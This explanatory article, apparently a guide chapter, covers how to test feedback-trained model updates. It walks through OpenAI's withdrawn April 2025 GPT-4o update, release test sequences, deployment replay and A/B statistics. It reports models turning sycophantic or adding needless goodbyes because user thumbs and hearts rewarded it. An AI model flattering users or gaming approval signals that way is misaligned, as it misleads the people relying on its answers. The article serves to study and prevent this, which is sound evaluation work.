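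Expert checks and reliable outcomes should take priority over user approval on questions of fact. Users should usually decide how the model treats them on matters of tone and personal values, as long as they have the relevant facts and the choice doesn't harm anyone else. Developers often don't have to choose between respecting users and protecting them, because they can ask for another rating once users are better informed. For example, the shoppers who liked their assistant at first changed their minds and regretted the purchase once they knew what they had bought.

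## Testing a feedback-trained update before release

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory, more recent data and a new use of feedback. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and for this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

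*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on offline tests, which use fixed prompts and involve no users. In the A/B test that followed, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

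The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it seemed off, because it flattered users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. So OpenAI had to choose between favorable measurements and a few experts' unease, and it went with the measurements.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

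OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday it began restoring the version from late March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the March one. OpenAI restored the March version anyway to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

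### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI added the thumbs reward, got good results from offline and A/B tests, had no release test for sycophancy, and released a flattering model. Its explanation for the flattery is less certain than these facts, and OpenAI called it an "early assessment". It thought each change might have contributed and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

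OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs reward by training the same update without it and comparing the two versions. OpenAI doesn't describe such an experiment in its statements about the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company reached a firmer conclusion internally, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The model's standing instructions, called a system message, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

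In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to value hands-on testing more, and to let volunteers try some updates early. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" but gave no details. It also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. HH did well on daily return, so that measure wouldn't have blocked its release.

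OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses and found 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users. Measuring sycophancy is a much better use of an A/B test than only asking which version users like. OpenAI still uses user preferences to train at least the router, which decides which GPT-5 model should answer. It has been less clear about whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the models that write the answers.

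### A test sequence

Suppose a developer has trained a coding assistant on complaints about commands that delete too many rows. These tests are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most, and each can catch a problem that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | In the database example | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out complaints | Complaints kept out of training | Training that didn't fix the reported fault |
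| Fresh cases of the same fault | Commands that overwrite or archive too many rows | A fix that works only for familiar wording |
| Unaffected domains | Legal questions, translation, relationship advice | Damage elsewhere |
| Sycophancy and safety tests | A user insists that a dangerous command is fine | Agreement or compliance that users reward |
| Human review | Database experts use the model freely for a day | Faults for which nobody has written a test |
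| Small A/B test | 1% of users get the new version | Problems that appear only in real use |
| Delayed follow-up | Check a week later whether users restored a backup | Errors and harm that users didn't notice at first |
| Rollback conditions | Return to the old version if failures pass a set limit | Rare problems that appear only at full scale |

If 300 people complained about the same command and the developer holds out 30 of those complaints at random, the test will consist of near-copies of the training data. Holding out all the feedback from some users, along with all feedback from the most recent weeks, avoids much of this overlap. The fresh cases should also include some where the lesson doesn't apply. For example, someone who wants to empty a temporary table doesn't need a `WHERE` clause, and a model that adds one has learned too broad a rule. In both tests, the grader should check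 for the specific fault users complained about, because LLM judges that compare whole answers can miss fixes.

Sycophancy tests need separate results for each domain because rates vary widely. Anthropic's 2026 figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, show sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Some tests should also run with user memory switched on. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) showed that the same model can answer the same question differently in a logged-in user's session than in a test without memory.

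Human reviewers should record their verdict before anyone sees the A/B results, so that good results don't influence it. They also need the power to delay a release. The GPT-4o episode supports this, but it is only one case. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good updates this power would delay.

For the delayed follow-up, the developer can keep the A/B groups separate for several weeks and ask users how the model's advice turned out. Whether users come back is a poor substitute for their answers, as HH showed.

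Before release, the developer should decide what would trigger a rollback, who would make the decision, and which version to restore. That version should have passed the same tests, or the rollback may restore part of the problem, as it did with GPT-4o. The developer should also exclude ratings collected while the faulty version was live from the next training run, because they may reward the answers that prompted the rollback.

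### Replaying real conversations

Written tests cover only the faults that someone thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for others. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then search the new answers for known and unknown faults. This method is well suited to testing fresh cases and unaffected domains, because a random sample of conversations includes every common kind of use.

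Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behavior would occur, then compared them with the actual rates in use. Across this and earlier GPT-5 models, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate might be 7 or 15. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in the GPT-5.4 study, when a behavior's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time.

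Some errors were much larger, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model over many turns. A developer with little traffic can replay public conversations from WildChat instead. In OpenAI's test, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from its own recent data.

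### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test shows how real users respond, but rare reactions make it surprisingly weak. Han and colleagues published the calculation for Meta's test of versions trained on heart reactions. Each version answered a million prompts, and about 0.1% of the original version's answers received a heart. Their test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_t - \hat p_c}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\dfrac{2}{N}}}$$

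Here $\hat p_t$ and $\hat p_c$ are the heart rates for the new and original versions, $\hat p$ is their average, and $N$ is the number of prompts per version. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. For the version with 9.7% more hearts, the difference is 0.000097 and the standard error is about 0.000046, so $z$ is 2.12. If the two versions had the same underlying heart rate, a difference at least this large would occur 3.4% of the time ($p = 0.034$). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05, which happens when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

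The last row applies the same formula to a domain with 5% of the traffic, assuming the same heart rate there.

| Comparison | Hearts, original version | Hearts, new version | $z$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, 9.7% more hearts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| All prompts, 28% more hearts | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5.87 | 0.000000004 |
| One domain, 28% more hearts | 50 | 64 | 1.31 | 0.19 |

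A 28% lift is easy to detect across the whole product, but in the small domain it is only 14 extra hearts, which could easily be chance. If the lift were real, a test of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 228,000 prompts per version in that domain, or 4.6 million overall. A 28% fall would probably go unnoticed too, so an A/B test that shows no significant loss in a small domain is weak evidence that the update did no harm there.

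Checking many domains increases the risk of false positives. With 20 independent domains and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The developer should choose the most important domains in advance and treat a significant difference in any other domain as a reason to run another test.

Instead of collecting more traffic, a developer can grade a random sample of conversations for the fault itself, which is usually far more common than a heart reaction. If 25% of relationship conversations are sycophantic, as in Anthropic's figures, grading about 1,250 of them from each version would detect a rise to 30% in four tests out of five.

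### Why a million prompts are not a million independent results

Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated $z$ as if every prompt were independent, even though users range from those who never give hearts to those who give them freely. If someone who leaves 20 hearts a week happens to get the new version, that one person accounts for about a fifth of the 97 extra hearts in the first row of the table, and the formula treats those 20 hearts as separate pieces of evidence.

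A standard correction multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per user and $\rho$ is how similar one user's reactions are to each other, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If each user sends 10 prompts and $\rho$ is 0.05, the variance is 1.45 times as large, $z$ falls from 2.12 to 1.76, and $p$ rises to 0.08. Even a $\rho$ of 0.02 would raise $p$ just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 28% lift would easily remain statistically significant after either correction.

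These values are invented, so they can't show that the 9.7% lift was due to chance, but the lift is less certain than $p = 0.034$ implies. The problem gets worse if a few people send most of the prompts. A developer can avoid it by calculating the uncertainty from differences between users, for example by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's prompts together, and measuring how much the lift varies.

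### Predicting reactions before release

A/B tests are slow and need a lot of traffic, so Meta also tried to predict their results. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They found a correlation of 0.95 between the versions' average scores from the heart reward model and the changes in hearts during their A/B tests.

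The correlation was close to 1, the value it would have if the ten points lay exactly on a rising straight line, so the reward model predicted very well which versions would earn more hearts. But with only ten versions, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99, and this applies to future versions only if they resemble past ones.

That assumption failed in a later Meta study. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested a model that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They compared its scores with changes in engagement over seven days of A/B testing. The model had done fairly well on earlier experiments, predicting the wrong direction in 8 of 286 comparisons. In the next 90 comparisons, it made 32 definite predictions, of which 22 were in the wrong direction and none were correct. In the following 113 comparisons,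 it made 72 definite predictions, of which 31 were in the wrong direction.

Nearly all the problems came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. A combined score that also accounted for tier never predicted the wrong direction in either batch, and 58 of its 75 definite predictions in the second batch were correct. But it wasn't clearly better than the original score at comparing models in the same tier, which is what developers do when they test small updates.

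Even a perfect prediction of hearts wouldn't show that the answers were good, because the correlation between the reward model's score and hearts doesn't measure accuracy or usefulness. In Meta's experiment, the average predicted chance of a heart rose from 2.2% to 2.6% and then 2.9% as the weight on hearts increased. Users did leave more hearts each time, as predicted, but the chatbot had become less helpful and was saying needless goodbyes. A similar score for thumbs-up would probably have favored HH, since the users in its A/B test liked it.

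Han and colleagues recommend using their score to block releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Li and colleagues use theirs to choose which versions to A/B test, and base the release decision on human judgment and the test results. They add that a six-hour return rate can't show whether people came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.
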